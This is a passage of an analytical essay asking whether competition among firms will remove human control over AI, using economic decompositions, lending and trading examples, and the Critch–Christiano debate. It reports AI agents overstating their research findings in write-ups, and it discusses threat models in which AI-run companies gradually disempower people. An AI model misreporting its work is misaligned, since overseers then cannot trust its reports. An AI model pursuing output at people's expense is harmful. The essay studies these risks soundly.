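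The argument also needs competition to displace those who resist. Otherwise, some companies or countries could keep people in charge and accept being somewhat poorer. *Human empowerment in an AI society* makes the related point that competitors with some slack can pursue other values without being punished for it. It opens by quoting the sentence about resisters and calls competition probably the most central of the processes that disempower people, though it adds that competition can also bring prosperity if it is inclusive and fair and its side effects are managed. Kulveit and colleagues describe the outcome as global and permanent, but it would be neither if even a few exceptions lasted.

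The choice of remedies also depends on the selection claim. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing income from AI and sharing it among people, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and strengthening democratic institutions. They recognise that a country acting alone can achieve only so much. Without the selection claim, a country that adopted these measures alone would mainly lose wealth, and its voters could decide how much they were willing to give up. If the claim is true, such a country eventually loses its influence to less careful rivals, so the measures need wide international agreement. Duvenaud expects AI to make such agreements easier to reach and enforce over time, even as people's influence declines, but he does not know whether the agreements will come before that influence is gone.

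## Checking whether firms are replaced or change their ways

Kulveit and colleagues expect rivals to displace firms that resist handing control to AI. This assumes that some firms will keep their old rules even as they shrink or close. Without such firms, a selection argument fails the conditions of variety and persistence.

### What each process leaves in the records

Suppose that a person signs off 80 per cent of an industry's loans, and that ten years later the figure is 45 per cent. A reader who sees only these two numbers might conclude that careful lenders are dying out. The records of the individual lenders tell a different story:

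| Lender | Share of all loans at the start | Signed off by a person | Share ten years later | Signed off by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | All | 40% | Half |
| B | 30% | All | 25% | All |
| C | 20% | None | 25% | None |
| D | 10% | All | Closed | – |
| E | Not yet founded | – | 10% | None |

Sign-off fell by 35 percentage points. Lender A halved its reviews, which accounts for 20 points, or 57 per cent of the fall. Lender C took 5 points of the market from B, another surviving lender, which accounts for 5 points, or 14 per cent. The other 10 points, or 29 per cent, came from a new lender, E, replacing D, which had closed.

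Lender A's switch would leave a dated record of the decision, such as a revised manual or a changed software setting, at a company that kept its customers. B and C would have the same manuals as before but different sales. D would appear in the registers as a closure and E as a new licence. Mergers can make a decision by managers look like the replacement of a firm. If A had bought D and abolished its sign-off, the register would record a closure.

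A rise in AI autonomy may also involve neither process. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a day and officers approve every decision. The lender then lets the system also send 4,000 payment reminders a day without approval. The share of the system's actions that a person approves falls from 100 to 20 per cent, but officers still approve every loan decision and no lender has lost a customer.

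### How economists split industry change

Economists have long made this kind of split for productivity. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used the US Census of Manufactures to compare plants in 1977 and 1987 within narrowly defined industries. One of their formulas, a relative of the Price equation that also counts new and closed plants, is:

ΔP = Σ s̄·Δp + Σ (p̄ − P̄)·Δs + Σ_new s·(p − P̄) − Σ_closed s·(p − P̄)

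Here p is a plant's productivity, s is its share of the industry and P is the industry average. A bar means the average of the values in the first and last years. The first sum measures change inside surviving plants, the second measures shifts in market share between them, and the last two measure entry and exit. If p is instead the share of loans that a person signs off, the formula gives the 20, 5 and 10 points in the lending example.

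Foster and her co-authors also used a version that weights each plant by its starting share and puts the combined effect of improving and growing in a separate term. Suppose lender A had grown from 40 to 50 per cent of the market while halving its reviews. This version would attribute 20 points to the switch and 5 to the combination of switch and growth. The averaging version splits those 5 points equally between the switch and the growth. Both versions are valid, so the size of the "selection" part depends somewhat on the choice of version.

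The results for 1977–87, as percentages of total productivity growth, were:

| Measure and version | Inside surviving plants | Share movement between them | Improvement combined with growth | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, starting weights | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| All inputs, average weights | 65 | 10 | – | 25 |
| Output per hour, starting weights | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
| Output per hour, average weights | 70 | 0 | – | 30 |

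Entry and exit contributed 25 to 30 per cent of growth on every measure. Shifts in market share between surviving plants contributed little, and most growth came from plants that stayed open and improved.

New mini-mills challenged the old integrated steel mills in these years, and entry and exit played a major role. But many existing mills also retooled, and Foster and colleagues attribute 93 per cent of the growth in steel's output per hour to change inside continuing plants. Many of those plants cut jobs as they improved, so their share of the industry's workforce fell. A lender that dismisses its loan officers could likewise seem to be losing market share in employment data, so a study of human control should measure firms by loans or revenue.

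The split between replacement and switching also depends on how long the study runs. Plants that closed within a single year had held about 2 per cent of employment, and new plants held about 1 per cent at the year's end. Over ten years the figures were 28 and 26 per cent. A study of AI agents that covers only a year or two will therefore find mostly switching, even if replacement turns out to be important later. Business conditions also affect the split. On the averaging method, change inside plants accounted for about half of productivity growth in downturns and about 80 per cent in upturns.

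### How far the pattern holds

Retail trade is the main exception. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all growth in labour productivity in the 1990s came from more productive new establishments displacing much less productive ones. But an establishment is a single shop, so when an existing chain opens a store and an independent shop closes, this counts as an entry and an exit, even if the chain is decades old.

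Studies of whole firms mostly resemble the manufacturing results. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, examined about 36,000 manufacturing firms in four countries between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, the movement of employment between surviving firms contributed 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and −1 per cent in Germany. They could not measure entry and exit, and they left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, so their data are of little use for studying start-ups. *Decomposing Aggregate Productivity* (2022), a US Census Bureau working paper, also attributes most growth to change within firms, and most of the rest to the exit of less productive firms.

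Young firms may matter more than these splits suggest. Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, found that American firms up to five years old accounted for almost half of growth between 1982 and 2013, three times their share of employment. They also found that most growth came from existing producers improving their own products. The two findings are compatible because a three-year-old company that improves its product counts toward both. A new practice could therefore arrive with young firms and spread as they grow, without those firms driving many others out.

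All these shares are somewhat uncertain. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026) show in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics* that the usual way of splitting change in a sample of firms gives biased results, and that correcting the bias meaningfully changes the results for India. A survey of one AI supplier's customers would have this problem, and it would also miss every firm that had closed.

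The larger difficulty is that findings about productivity may not apply to human control. A lender can abolish human sign-off by changing a setting, whereas a steel mill needs years to rebuild its furnaces, so switching might account for an even larger share of a decline in control than of productivity growth. But if regulators bind existing lenders more tightly than new ones, entry might account for a larger share.

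### What is known about AI agents

Anthropic's new default for Claude Code was a clear case of firms changing their ways, since the customers who accepted it were the same companies as before. Journalists reported an approval rule at Amazon that would have been a change in the opposite direction, but Amazon denied it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when approval requirements can be relaxed, so that agents earn their autonomy. An organisation that followed this advice would give up some approvals every year. It might be dropping only the checks that no longer caught anything, and it could reinstate them if the agent's record worsened, but an outsider might still conclude that competition was eroding human control.

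It is harder to tell whether firms with little oversight grow faster. Anthropic's figure of 25 per cent more code changes among customers on the new setting measures the use of a tool, and a firm can ship more code without gaining customers. A comparison of growth rates would also have to account for fast growth causing firms to reduce oversight. For example, a software company that doubles its sales in a year may be unable to hire reviewers fast enough and so let agents work unsupervised.

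Foster and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Doms, Dunne and Troske, which found that manufacturing plants with advanced technologies were more likely to be highly productive, but that adopting the technologies was only weakly related to changes in productivity. The plants that adopted them seem to have been more productive already. If well-run companies are also the first to trust AI agents, they will outgrow the others for reasons that have little to do with oversight. A convincing study would follow firms from before they loosened control and compare them with similar firms that did not.

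New firms need to be studied separately. In some of the growth models that Foster and her co-authors review, only new plants can use a new technology, so it spreads through entry and exit. In others, existing plants can retool. AI agents seem easy to retool for, since an old company can subscribe to the same service as a new one. But the old company's organisation may be harder to change than its software. An established lender has a department of loan officers and perhaps a union agreement, while a start-up may never hire a loan officer. If a survey asked companies whether they had reduced human approval in the past year, that start-up would truthfully answer no, even though no loan officer approves its loans.

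The World Economic Forum (2017) summarised research by Foster, Grim and colleagues on the American productivity boom of the late 1990s. In their account, an innovation brings new firms into an industry and older firms try to adapt, so productivity becomes more unequal. Resources flow to the most productive firms only afterwards. If AI agents follow this course, the early signs of selection would be new firms with different rules and a widening gap in performance. Selection could therefore come later even if market shares are stable in 2026. A wave of start-ups without human sign-off would not prove that it was coming, because many of them may fail.

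### Too easy to change, or too hard

The arguments in the three texts require human control to disappear widely and stay gone, and these requirements are hard to meet together. Control would disappear most easily if firms could drop it at will, but firms can usually resume practices that they can drop at will.

If control is easy to change, managers can quickly abolish sign-off without any lender having to close. They can also bring it back if bad loans become more expensive, a court holds them liable or customers ask for it. The outcome then depends on what managers, owners and lawmakers choose. They may choose badly, and each may be waiting for the others to act, but this differs from Hendrycks's prediction that resisters will be eliminated.

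If control is hard to change, selection can act on the differences between firms, but only as fast as firms grow, shrink and close. American manufacturing gives a rough idea of the pace. Suppose every firm starts with human control, no surviving firm ever drops it, and every new firm begins without it. If new firms reach 26 per cent of activity after ten years, as new plants did, the share of activity under human control falls to 74 per cent. After another decade at the same rate, it is about 55 per cent (0.74² ≈ 0.55). AI may speed up the turnover of firms, and new firms without control might grow larger than new plants did in the 1980s. Still, this process would give governments time to notice and respond, which they largely lack in Christiano's second story.

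The best way out of the dilemma is to argue that control is easy to drop and hard to restore. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect this beyond the fading skills of overseers. People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the expertise to supervise it. Careless feedback may also shape the systems that people must later oversee, since developers commonly train models on human feedback. A lender that dismissed its officers five years ago cannot restore meaningful sign-off by changing the setting back, because the people signing would be unable to tell a good file from a bad one.

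With such a ratchet, control can become rare even if firms with it and firms without it grow at the same rate. Suppose that every year 10 per cent of the firms with human control drop it, and 2 per cent of the firms without it bring it back. If all firms start with control, about 40 per cent still have it after ten years, and the share eventually settles at one in six (2 / (10 + 2)). If 5 per cent bring it back each year, the share settles at one in three. In this version the outcome depends mainly on the rate of restoration, which people can influence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate overseers and preserve their skills in the work itself, which would keep a return possible. However, their evidence concerns the attention and skills of individuals. A company whose staff have lost a skill can sometimes hire people who have it, as long as other employers or training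 colleges still produce them.

### Imitation as a substitute for selection

Defenders of the selection claim can reply that whether firms are replaced or change their ways matters less than it seems, because firms copy successful rivals. Alchian compared imitation to heredity and described many business conventions, such as standard mark-ups, as "codified imitations of observed success".

A small calculation supports this reply. Suppose half of all lenders make loans without an officer's sign-off and earn more than the others, and no lender grows or shrinks. Each year every lender looks at one other lender picked at random. If a lender with sign-off looks at one without it, there is a 10 per cent chance that it copies the other. After a year, 52.5 per cent of lenders have no sign-off (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). If instead nobody copied and the lenders without sign-off grew 10 per cent faster,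 their share of lending would be 52.4 per cent. The two shares stay close in later years too. So even if no firm went bankrupt, that would not refute Hendrycks or Kulveit and colleagues, provided that firms were copying a practice because it was profitable.

The philosophy of biology supports treating such copying as inheritance. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) adopts Godfrey-Smith's definition, by which one thing replicates another if the two are similar and the original helped to cause the similarity. A lender that abolishes sign-off because it watched a rival prosper without it meets this definition. Two lenders that lose sign-off because a shared supplier changed a setting have not copied each other, however similar they become. An investigator can look for this difference in how the change spreads. Imitation should spread from visibly successful firms to others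 that know of them, often over several years, while a supplier's change of default reaches all its customers at about the same time.

Hodgson and Knudsen also point out that people copy behaviour rather than whatever produced it. A lender can see that its successful rival has no loan officers but may miss the real reason for the rival's success, so imitation can spread a practice that harms the firms that copy it. Loans that nobody checked may take years to default, and until they do, the lenders seem worth copying. This makes the loss of human control more likely than a comparison of true costs would suggest.

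But imitation can also restore control. Alchian wrote that a firm's success often depends on its willingness to abandon an imitated rule at the right time, and that observers call those who break with custom innovators if they succeed and reckless if they fail. One public disaster at a lender without officers could lead every lender to copy those that require human approval. Firms also create new practices when they copy imperfectly. A lender that meant to follow its rival but kept officers for its largest loans might do better than its rival, and others would then copy it.

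Imitation and growth also have different effects on firms that keep human control. When rivals outgrow a lender that keeps its loan officers, its market share shrinks whether or not its managers change their minds. If rivals only copy one another, the lender becomes unusual but keeps its customers, and a cooperative bank or a cautious insurer could continue this way indefinitely. Copying can therefore make human control rare, but firms that keep it are displaced only if doing so loses them customers or money.

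## Checking whether human control costs the firms that keep it

A firm loses customers or money by keeping human control only if that control is expensive, and the expense depends on what the people do. A firm can stop having people approve every action its AI system takes and still have them check some actions, set the system's goals and be able to switch it off. Christiano, Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues mostly write as if a firm must keep or lose all these powers together, and none of them estimates the cost of any one power.

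### The price of each part

Take the lender whose AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a day, and let its business grow a hundredfold. With invented figures, its daily costs might look like this:

| What people do | At 1,000 applications | At 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Check 50 decisions | $500 | $500 |
| Set and revise the goals | $1,000 | $1,000 |
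| Stand by to stop the system | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Only the cost of approval grows in step with the work the AI does, so a forecast that AI will soon do far more work mainly implies that approval will cost more.

The lender's officers were worth their pay only when they prevented more losses than they cost. A reviewer can also cause losses, by overturning a decision that was right. The average gain from one review is:

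p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M − c

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and L is the loss the error would have caused. The chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision is f, the resulting loss is M, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay.

Suppose a software company reviews changes that AI makes to its programs. Two in a hundred contain a serious error, reviewers catch half of these, and each error would cost $20,000. A review then saves $200 on average. If it costs $150 and reviewers never reject good work, the company gains $50 per review. A better model that makes half as many errors reduces the saving to $100, so the company now loses $50 per review. But if the change affects the payment system and an error would cost $500,000, the review still saves $2,500. As AI improves, review therefore becomes unprofitable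 for changes where errors cost little long before it does for changes where they cost a lot.

Checking a sample, by contrast, is a way to find out how often the system fails. Say a software update makes the lender's system approve bad loans in 2 per cent of cases. Officers who check 50 decisions a day have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one bad loan on the first day, and a 95 per cent chance within three days (1 − 0.98^150). Without the sample, the lender might not notice until borrowers stopped paying a year later. However, the sample is nearly useless against a single decision that could bankrupt the company. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, the officers have a one in twenty chance of checking that one, and they would check it only after the system had acted.

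Setting goals takes a few people a few hours, but the goals themselves can reduce profit. A lender that forbids its system to charge more than 30 per cent interest gives up some profitable loans. That loss comes from the goal the managers chose, not from human control, since managers who want only profit can set goals just as firmly. Having people choose the goals slows a firm down mainly when the goals have to change faster than people can meet to revise them.

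The power to stop a system costs more than the switch itself, which is almost free. Someone needs to be watching, have the authority to act, and know that the business can carry on without the system. The last requirement is the expensive one, because the lender needs spare officers to keep lending while the system is off, and more of them as it grows. False alarms also cost money. The power to stop is worth most where errors pile up quickly.

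### Experiments on people who check AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that required people to create something. The combination tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

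A reviewer can make a good system worse by overturning more correct decisions than the number of errors they fix. If the AI errs in 4 decisions out of 100, and the reviewer corrects two of the errors but overturns three correct decisions, the number of errors rises to 5, and the firm has also paid for the review. This supports the assumption that control lowers performance, and it should apply to more tasks as AI improves.

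But most of these experiments tested having a person make the final decision in every case, which is the most expensive part of control. They used systems that are now years out of date, and they measured average accuracy, which barely reflects rare disasters.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used an online fact-checking experiment to look for a better way to divide work between people and AI. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI seemed sure. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and passed the uncertain ones to people with its prediction. Almost all the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the predictions added very little.

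A Swedish trial of breast screening tested a similar arrangement with more at stake. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported results for about 106,000 women, assigned at random either to this routine or to screening in which an AI system first scored each image for risk. Two radiologists then read the highest-scoring images and one read the rest, with the AI marking suspicious areas. In the AI group, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. In a 2026 follow-up, the AI group had no more cancers that surfaced between screenings than the other group.

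In this trial, less human review came with better results, but a person still read every image, so the trial did not test removing the last reader. It suggests that a hospital that insisted on two readers for everyone would be at a disadvantage, but gives no reason to think the same of a hospital with one reader.

### How much steering AI-written code needs

Software is a harder test for human control because AI has advanced further there than in most work. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75 per cent of its new production code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn (Blake 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*). Engineers approved all of that code, so the share written by AI does not measure how much control people have given up.

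Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and found that people remained involved even where AI had taken over some components. If people are still needed in that many changes, a rival that removed them would lose far more than it saved. The figure does not separate changes that people had to rescue from changes that they chose to guide, so it is probably an upper limit on how often steering benefits the firm.

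It could also soon be out of date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If that pace held, the length would grow tenfold in a year. But models still fail half the time on tasks of this length, so a person or an automated check has to identify the failures.

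That is easy when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Faster AI can increase the competitive disadvantage of keeping humans in control, even if the people work as quickly as before. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 20 deciding what to try and judging the results. AI then does the other 80 hours of work in 8. The project now takes 28 hours, and the people account for 71 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent. A rival that leaves them out finishes in 8 hours, three and a half times as fast. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale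 2026) describes this problem in software companies, where reviewing code has become the next bottleneck after writing it. This delay is a stronger reason to expect competition to remove human control than the wages of reviewers.

The rival's 8 hours are an advantage only if its results are as good. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise a test in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best of them achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. They also overstated their findings in their write-ups. A laboratory that left out the judging would have saved time but adopted a much weaker method on the basis of an overstated report.

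Other evidence points to a growing contribution from AI. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the company's October finding, unless much changed in a few weeks or he meant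 help to its scientists that had not yet increased the overall pace.

None of these figures isolates the effect of human control. Anthropic may have doubled its speed with people in charge, but we don't know how fast it would have gone without them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers track such things directly, including whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up with the research. It gives the reason that tests of what AI can do may not reflect what happens inside companies.

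In *Beyond the copilot*, the McKinsey consultants Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues (2026) describe organisations that doubled productivity across large parts of their software teams, while others saw little gain or even a loss. Among other changes, the successful ones had built ways of verifying work that kept pace with the faster production. This is weak evidence, since McKinsey sells advice on such changes and the successful firms may have been better run to begin with. Some of the verification was probably automated too, and automated verification protects the product without necessarily leaving people more control.

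### Firms that brought people back

A firm can also learn that it misjudged the costs. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents by its own estimate. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks. Its staff union had pointed out that calls were increasing.

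These cases are about labour rather than control. A customer service agent who answers the telephone does not control the AI system that answers other calls, and managers were in charge at both companies throughout. The cases do show that a firm can at first badly overestimate what it will save by removing people. They can't show how often this happens, because a company that cuts staff and does well has nothing to reverse and attracts less attention.

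### The case of securities trading

Stock trading went through this change earlier than lending or software. Human specialists still handled much of the trading on the New York Stock Exchange until it widened automatic execution in 2006 and 2007. The exchange did so partly under pressure from electronic rivals and partly because new rules fully protected only prices that traders could reach automatically. Hendershott and Moulton, in *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality* (2011), found that the time to execute a market order fell from about ten seconds to less than one. Trading firms' own systems became faster still. When a computer sends thousands of orders a second, no person can approve each one, so in this kind of trading that approval disappeared.

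Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, showed what could happen when the other parts of control were weak. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, described the events in a 2013 order. Before trading opened on 1 August 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders, and nobody checked the installation. An obsolete function on the eighth server started running again, and Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

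Several of the failures were human. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the problem before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The engineers had the power to stop the system but did not know what to stop, and when they tried to fix the fault, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

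Investors rescued Knight with $400 million and took most of the company, which merged with a rival the following year. A selection argument about trading would also have to account for Knight losing its independence because of its poor controls. In response, the industry relied on limits that people set in advance and machines enforce, rather than asking people to approve orders again.

Some of these brakes came from private companies. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The recovery began after an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a leading futures contract for five seconds. Other brakes came from the SEC, which required brokers to place automatic checks between their customers' orders and the market. That rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC's $12 million fine against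 Knight was the first penalty under the rule.

The trading case therefore supports a narrower prediction than the three texts make. Competition removed human approval of each order, because approval was slow and speed was worth money. It did not remove people's power to set limits and halt trading, which costs a fast firm very little until the limit is reached. It is uncertain whether competition alone would have preserved these controls, because the regulator also helped keep them in place. Limits are also easier to check in trading than in many uses of AI. A computer can detect when a position exceeds $2 million, but a hospital has no comparable number for detecting that its system is giving subtly bad advice.

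### What sign-off is worth when errors are rare

A hypothetical firm pays $2 million a year for people to sign off its AI system's largest transactions, which reduces the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. Removing sign-off saves $2 million and adds $1.5 million in expected losses (0.03 × $50 million), so the firm gains $0.5 million a year on average. A large bank that could absorb the loss would be right to remove sign-off.

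If a $50 million loss would ruin the firm, the average is a poor guide. The firm's chance of lasting 20 years is 82 per cent with sign-off (0.99^20) and 44 per cent without it (0.96^20). Like the lenders whose disasters came at different times, the firms without sign-off might still gain ground as a group. If each has capital of $50 million and reinvests what it saves, the group gains less than 1 per cent a year on the firms with sign-off, while more than half of its members fail within 20 years. The owner of one such firm and an observer of the whole market could reasonably disagree about whether sign-off pays.

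Managers would also find it hard to learn the true odds of a disaster. About two in three firms without sign-off would get through their first ten years without one (0.96^10), each with $20 million more than a rival that kept sign-off, so paying reviewers would seem to have been a waste of money.

Owners do not always bear the whole loss either. Suppose the firm has only $20 million of capital, so its creditors and customers bear the other $30 million. Leaving aside future profits, removing sign-off now gains the owners $1.4 million a year (2 − 0.03 × 20) instead of $0.5 million. The extra $0.9 million is expected loss shifted to creditors and customers. Insurance would reduce the incentive to remove sign-off. An insurer that charged the expected loss plus a third would add $2 million a year to the premium of a firm without sign-off, which would cancel the saving. With a higher margin, keeping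 sign-off would be cheaper.

The firm has more than two choices, however. Suppose that checking a sample and keeping staff ready to stop the system costs $0.6 million a year and holds the chance of the loss to 1.5 per cent:

| Arrangement | Yearly cost of control | Average yearly loss | Total | Chance of lasting 20 years if the loss is ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every large transaction | $2.0m | $0.5m | $2.50m | 82% |
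| No sign-off | $0 | $2.0m | $2.00m | 44% |
| Sample checks and a power to stop | $0.6m | $0.75m | $1.35m | 74% |

With these numbers the partial arrangement costs less than both of the others, so competition on price would favour it. That result depends on the cheaper controls leaving the chance at 1.5 per cent. If they left it at 3 per cent, the partial arrangement would cost $2.1 million, and having no control would be cheaper on average. For most uses of AI nobody knows which figure is closer, and the answer differs from one use to another.

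### Critch and Christiano on the size of the advantage

Critch and Christiano argued about the same quantity in 2021, on a much larger scale. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch imagined a "production web" of AI-run companies that trade with one another and pursue output above all, until they use up resources people need to live. Critch argued that organisations that aim only to acquire more resources tend to beat those with other aims, such as people having good relationships with their children.

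Christiano replied that preserving human values seemed to require very little loss of efficiency, even over cosmological time. A company can invest as ruthlessly as its rivals and let its owners decide later how to use the proceeds. Feeding people is also cheap for an economy that has grown enormously. Critch accepted that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he expected companies that ignored human values to pull ahead quickly in the early years, before anyone could agree to stop them.

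Christiano and Critch were partly estimating different things. Christiano had in mind the cost of providing for people, and Critch the delay from consulting them. Suppose two companies could each grow by 20 per cent a year, and one gives up a thousandth of its capital every year to support people. After fifty years it is still 95 per cent as large as the other (0.999^50). If instead it consults its board so often that it grows by only 10 per cent a year, it is 42 per cent as large as the other after ten years.

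Christiano asked why an AI chief executive that served its board well would not just tell the directors what was going wrong. Critch answered that by then the board would have told it to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company. He expected each board to wish that the others would not do this, but thought they would fail to strike a bargain. Christiano did not accept that such a system was serving its board. He compared it to an assistant who does what you want only when you check on him every day and otherwise takes your property for himself, which he considered a failure to do the job.

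One reader of the exchange suspected that the two men were imagining different check-ins. If a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, a company can keep doing them, and a system that goes astray without them had only minor faults. If each check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, few companies could keep doing them, and the system's faults must be serious.

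Critch also thought that reliability is the main factor in deciding when to deploy a technology, so progress on reliability would bring deployment forward more than it would make the finished product safer. This somewhat limits his own argument, since buyers who insist on reliable systems will punish careless companies first. But the problem he had in mind remains, because a system can be perfectly reliable for the company that bought it and still harm everyone else.

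A careless company can have a large and lasting advantage over one that consults its owners only if its AI is good enough to run the business without them but bad at doing what they would have wanted. If the AI were good at both, the careful company could let it work undisturbed too, and if it were bad at both, the careless company would lose money. Christiano describes the dangerous combination in his story of measurable goals, where a system excels at whatever its makers can score and neglects the rest. METR's results from November 2026 show a somewhat similar pattern, with fast gains on tasks that a program can check and weaker performance on tasks that need judgement.

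## Checking how strongly and how fast markets select

Even where human control costs more than it saves, a firm that keeps it disappears only gradually, and only if its lower profit keeps its growth slower over time. How long this takes depends on the growth gap, the difference in yearly growth rate between competitors without human control and those with it.

### From a growth gap to a number of years

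Suppose firms with human control start with business worth A and grow at a yearly rate a, while firms without it start at B and grow at a rate b. With steady compound growth, they have A·exp(at) and B·exp(bt) after t years. Write g for the growth gap, b − a. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the odds of human control, meaning the amount of business with it for every unit without it:

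odds after t years = (A / B) · exp(−gt)

A practice with half the market has odds of 1, and one with a tenth has odds of 1/9, so the fall from a half to a tenth takes ln 9 / g years, or about 2.2 divided by the growth gap g. If human control starts with 99 per cent of the market, its odds are 99, and the fall to a tenth takes about three times as long.

| Growth gap | From half the market to a tenth | From 99 per cent to a tenth |
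|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 110 years | 340 years |
| 10 percentage points | 22 years | 68 years |
| 50 percentage points | 4.4 years | 14 years |

The right-hand column applies wherever nearly every firm still has human control. At a gap of 10 points, a few pioneers without it need 24 years to grow from 1 to 10 per cent of the market. At the end, firms with human control take another 24 years to shrink from 10 to 1 per cent. These times assume that the gap stays constant and that no firm changes its practice, and they would be shorter if firms copied the pioneers.

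### From a cost to a growth gap

A practice that costs 1 per cent of revenue can slow a firm's growth by much less than 1 percentage point. Take a firm with $100 million of revenue, $100 million of capital, and oversight staff who cost $1 million a year more than they save. The cost is tax-deductible, so at a tax rate of 25 per cent the owners lose $750,000. They would have reinvested 40 per cent of that, or $300,000, and paid themselves the rest. The firm's capital therefore grows 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals'. At that rate, its market share would take about 730 years to fall from a half to a tenth.

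A rival without oversight could instead pass its saving on to customers. If a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 5 per cent, the rival makes that gain once and then grows as before. But where buyers always take the cheapest offer, as in some bulk commodities, the same cut could win nearly every customer within months. The cost of oversight also matters more when margins are thin, since it would take the whole profit of a wholesaler that earns 1 per cent of revenue.

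AI could make the same cost far more damaging, because a firm whose workers are mostly software may need little capital of its own. If it has $10 million of capital for $100 million of revenue and reinvests all its after-tax profit, the $1 million lowers its growth rate by 7.5 percentage points, which shortens the 730 years to 29.

The delay from human review also creates a growth gap. Suppose a firm reinvests its earnings in cycles, each of which enlarges it by 5 per cent. A cycle takes four weeks if AI runs it alone and five if people review the plan. A firm without review therefore completes 13 cycles a year and a firm with review completes 10.4, which gives a growth gap of about 13 points (2.6 × ln 1.05 ≈ 0.127). Now suppose better AI shortens its part of the cycle to one week, while the review still takes a week. The firm without review completes 52 cycles a year and the other 26, so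 the gap is about 127 points, and the market share of firms with human review falls from half to a tenth in less than two years.

Growth like that cannot last, however. A firm that grows by 5 per cent a week becomes more than twelve times larger in a year, so it soon runs short of customers, chips or electricity. Once those shortages limit its growth, a week of review slows it much less.

A firm's ability to expand may matter more than how cheaply it produces. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* attributes about two thirds of the differences in firm size within industries to differences in technology and the rest to productivity. The largest firms stand out because their methods work well at large scale, and they are less productive than somewhat smaller firms. A company that requires human approval of every decision might therefore stay small even if each approval costs little.

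### How closely growth follows productivity

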